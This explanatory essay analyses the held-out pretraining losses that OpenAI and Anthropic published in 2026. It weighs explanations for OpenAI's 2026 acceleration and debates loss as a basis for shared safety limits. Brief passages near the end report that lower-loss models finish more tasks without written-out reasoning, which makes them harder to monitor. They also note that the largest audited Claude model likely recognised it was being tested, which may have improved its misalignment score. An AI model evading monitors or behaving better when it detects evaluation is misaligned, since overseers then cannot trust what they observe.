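Outsiders don't have the weights or training logs of the largest closed models, or smaller models built by the same recipe. But in late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the held-out loss of their base models going back several years. Researchers can use these records to test how much they can infer from loss alone.

### OpenAI's record

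OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). They cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. The test text is a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the company kept out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI had tracked its models' perplexity privately since at least 2019.

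overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732. The geometric mean probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4, 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48% for the unreleased model.

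The loss did not fall steadily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Two days after OpenAI's post, the evaluation organisation METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026, written with Tom Cunningham), which fitted two straight-line segments to the losses. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fit excluded the unreleased model, and including it would probably have made the recent fall look even steeper.

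The factor of seven is imprecise. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The later segment covers less than a year. The 13 models may also come from fewer than 13 pretraining runs, since GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss and may share a base model.

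Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, as Cotra and Denain note. If a scaling law has a floor, multiplying compute by a fixed factor always removes the same fraction of the loss above that floor. For example, if the loss starts 0.30 above the floor and each year's extra compute removes a tenth of the excess, the loss falls by 0.030 in the first year, 0.027 in the second and 0.024 in the third.

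The loss could fall seven times as fast on the same curve only if the logarithm of effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods and data) grew at least seven times as fast. If effective compute had previously tripled every year, it would now have to grow about 2,200-fold a year, which is hard to believe. If it had previously grown only 1.5-fold a year, 17-fold would be enough. A very slow period before 2026 is therefore probably part of the explanation.

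### Explanations for the break

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, provides independent evidence of such a slow period. It reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was focusing on post-training, which would have taken too long with a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, so a return to larger pretraining runs could explain some of the fall, but OpenAI has not published the compute used for each point. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

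A related explanation, which the pseudonymous gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. Around March 2026, close to the break, OpenAI had a new model code-named Spud, which its co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, once pretraining was fixed, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing capacity that it had been unable to exploit. gw considers this the default explanation unless another proves better, but does not claim that it is definitely true.

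The loss figures give this account some support. GPT-4.5, from early 2025, had a loss of 0.876, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same in 2026, so the first part of the recent fall only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached. But the loss fell by 0.141 in total from o3, whose 0.902 was typical of the flat period, to GPT-6.2 Astra. The return to GPT-4.5's level accounts for 0.026 of that, less than a fifth. The backlog of research would have to explain much of the rest.

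If the flat period was only a delay, the average rate of decline over the whole record is a better guide to future losses than the rate in either segment. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of the recent rate.

AI-assisted research could also have contributed, since AI systems now write code and run experiments. The timing fits this explanation, but the timing of Spud fits too. According to OpenAI's post, a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. On this view, AI's largest effect on pretraining is still to come, although smaller effects may already have begun.

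AI assistance is compatible with the other explanations, because it could lower the loss only through a change in methods, data or compute. Better data is a likely route. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data look like the kind an automated researcher could find by training on several versions of the data and keeping the best. Finding that better data caused the break would therefore not show whether people or AI had improved the data.

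Two further explanations concern the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI confirms in its documentation for the gpt-oss models that GPT-4o uses the newer tokeniser, o200k. If the newer tokens were 5% longer on OpenAI's code, the loss per token would be 5% higher for the same quality of prediction, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to 0.861 on the old scale. Spreading this hidden improvement of 0.043 over the years before the break would raise the early rate to about 0.035 a year, so the later rate would be about four times as high instead of seven.

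That change happened in 2024, so it could have made the early years look flatter but could not have caused a fall in 2026. A second, unannounced change could have caused one, but to explain the whole fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the new tokens would have to be about 16% shorter. The earlier change enlarged the vocabulary, which usually makes tokens longer.

The test set is another possible source of error. OpenAI acknowledges that it is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the shape, because all the models predict the same text, so much of the error cancels in comparisons between them. A bias towards newer models is harder to rule out. Recent models train on more code, so a test made of code may exaggerate their general progress.

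In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of open-weight base models on code, web text and miscellaneous data, all published after the models' training data ended. The three results were strongly correlated, and the choice between them made little difference to the main finding. This weakens the objection about code in general, but newer OpenAI models may still have trained on other files from the same codebase, which would make the held-out files easier to predict.

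Several of these explanations fit the published losses equally well. Cotra and Denain discuss what further data would help, and the table lists evidence that could distinguish between the explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| More compute | Compute for each base model, to see whether the 2026 models lie on the curve fitted to earlier ones |
| Better methods or data | Small models trained with the 2025 and 2026 recipes at equal compute |
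| AI assistance | Records of which improvements AI agents found, and of how many experiments staff completed before and after adopting them |
| Recovery from earlier failures | Losses of abandoned runs, the dates of the main improvements, and whether the fall slows once the backlog is used up |
| Change of tokeniser | The same losses in bits per byte |
| Unrepresentative test set | Losses on several other texts, with error estimates |

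### Anthropic's record

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws study, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's loss curve. The values below come from a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

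| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Three unreleased models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225 |

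These values are about a third of OpenAI's, but the difference doesn't show that Anthropic's models predict text better, because each company measured loss on its own code and the units may differ. If OpenAI's tokens averaged four bytes, for example, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 nats per token would be 0.33 bits per byte, close to the top of Anthropic's range.

Percentage changes avoid the problem of units. OpenAI's loss fell by 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2. The comparison is still unreliable because the two texts probably have different irreducible losses. A 24% fall is a greater achievement if most of the original loss was irreducible.

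Comparing each company with its own past is safer. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was still falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat.

The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell by roughly 0.02 to 0.03 a year, depending on the date used for Fable 5.2. If the series ends with the unreleased November model instead, the rate is 0.043. METR left the unreleased model out of its fit for OpenAI. If Anthropic's is also left out, Anthropic's loss fell less than twice as fast in 2026 as in the early years, while OpenAI's fell about seven times as fast.

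Anthropic's figures also suggest that loss can fall without much larger training runs. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations each, many of them far less. This figure covers single training runs and excludes the experiments that led to them, so it does not show that finding the improvements took little compute.

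### Models with equal loss and unequal capability

Kaplan objects to relying on loss mainly because it misses what post-training adds. Anthropic scores models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 gives the following values for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
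| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. The frontier score on the public index has been rising by about 16.6 points a year, so if the scales are similar, this difference represents about 16 months of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, so a limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. The three Claude Sonnet models with a loss of 0.279 also differ in score, at 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

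This is good evidence that similar base models can lead to very different finished models. It does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o3 also writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Epoch AI notes that developers increased reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and the compute used to produce answers within the same few months. Progress sped up at around that time on all the capability measures it examined except one based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Post-training had not focused on such conditions, which may be why.

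Ivanov estimated how much models improve without any change in loss. The study covered 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's capability score from its release date and the tokeniser-adjusted perplexity of its base model. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress would therefore continue if perplexity were capped.

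The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The release date is also a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, including distillation and training on the test task. Some of the 6.9 points may come from better preparation for benchmarks. But developers facing a real cap would have reason to put more effort into post-training, so scores at a fixed loss could rise faster than they did in the past.

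The opposite mismatch appears in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster but broad capability indices did not rise correspondingly faster. In a research note of 5 December, the METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, as Techkoll reports. For example, an index could rise by 16 points in each of two years while the contribution of better pretraining grew fivefold, from 2 points to 10, if the contribution of better use of long outputs fell from 14 to 6. METR presents this as a possible explanation, and its notes get less review than its reports.

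### Trends pooled across companies

Capability trends can also mislead when they combine several companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (LessWrong, November 2026) examines the best score on the Epoch index over time. The rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but this acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar that year. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and the company then took the lead.

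The pooled trend can hide this. For example, companies A and B might both start at 100 points. A gains 8 points in the first year and 16 in every later year. B gains 10 points in each of the first two years and 20 in every later year. The best scores at the end of the first four years are 110, 124, 140 and 160, so the yearly gains are 10, 14, 16 and 20. The frontier seems to accelerate continuously, although each company sped up only once.

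nostalgebraist therefore asks whether the Anthropic speed-up that METR had reported earlier that month was simply large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later than at OpenAI. Many readers had attributed it to AI assistance with research, an explanation that nobody had proposed for OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024. The argument makes AI assistance less necessary as an explanation but does not exclude it, because the same doubling could have different causes at different companies.

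Even one company's trend depends on which models it includes. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's capability scores using only public models, only Opus models, or only the largest family available at the time. A single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the scores quite well. This combination of a jump and a moderate acceleration differs from the hypothesis METR had rejected in its assessment, which was a jump alone.

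Reinforcement learning cannot directly explain the break in OpenAI's loss, because that loss is measured on models before reinforcement learning. It could contribute indirectly if reasoning models wrote or selected better pretraining data. So OpenAI seems to have had two breaks about two years apart, one in capability and one in loss, and the timing of both was different at Anthropic. If general access to AI coding agents were the main cause of the break in loss, the two companies' losses would probably have started falling faster at about the same time and by similar amounts. Anthropic's weaker acceleration is some evidence against this, though the companies may have adopted such agents at different speeds.

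### Loss as a shared measure

Pachocki proposes that developers use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. He starts from the view that pretraining trains a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and that most other methods only use the intelligence this produces. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team held a similar view and preferred loss to task benchmarks.

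Loss also summarises broad ability in one number, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has yet tested. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks. Loss may also track a risk that a capability index would miss. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts this finding.

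Pretraining loss is less useful for predicting particular abilities. OpenAI reports that a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and it expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The link between a loss of 0.76 and mathematical ability became known only afterwards. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's forecast for the lower losses doesn't include a specific ability to test for.

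Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that loss leaves out the contribution of reinforcement learning. This is a strong objection to a limit on loss alone, but Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as common limits based on loss "and other measurements". If those included the capability of finished models, they would have reflected o3's gains from reinforcement learning.

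The second drawback is that developers could easily make their loss look worse without necessarily harming the finished model. They could decay the learning rate less at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training data. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be extremely capable even though its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite.

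Lowering the probability a model gives every correct token by 9% would raise its loss by 0.094 nats, enough to hide about seven months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate. A developer could do this with little commercial harm because customers do not pay for low loss, whereas to get a low capability score it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Such manipulation is less likely in the past records because both companies used loss to guide their own research and had no limit to avoid.

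Kaplan's third concern is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and intensive training can amplify the effects of a single badly designed reward. Kaplan cites four Claude models that went through post-training at the same time as evidence that stronger base models generalise better from alignment training. From smallest to largest, their misalignment scores in automated audits were 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. There were only four models, and the largest was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could have improved its score.

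A company can monitor its own progress on private code, and Mowshowitz considers this enough for a start. A common limit would require at least one test text that all the companies have kept out of training and a single unit such as bits per byte, though the tokeniser would still have some influence on the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees'. They could run both companies' base models on the same unpublished text and check whether either company had changed its training in a way that inflated the loss.
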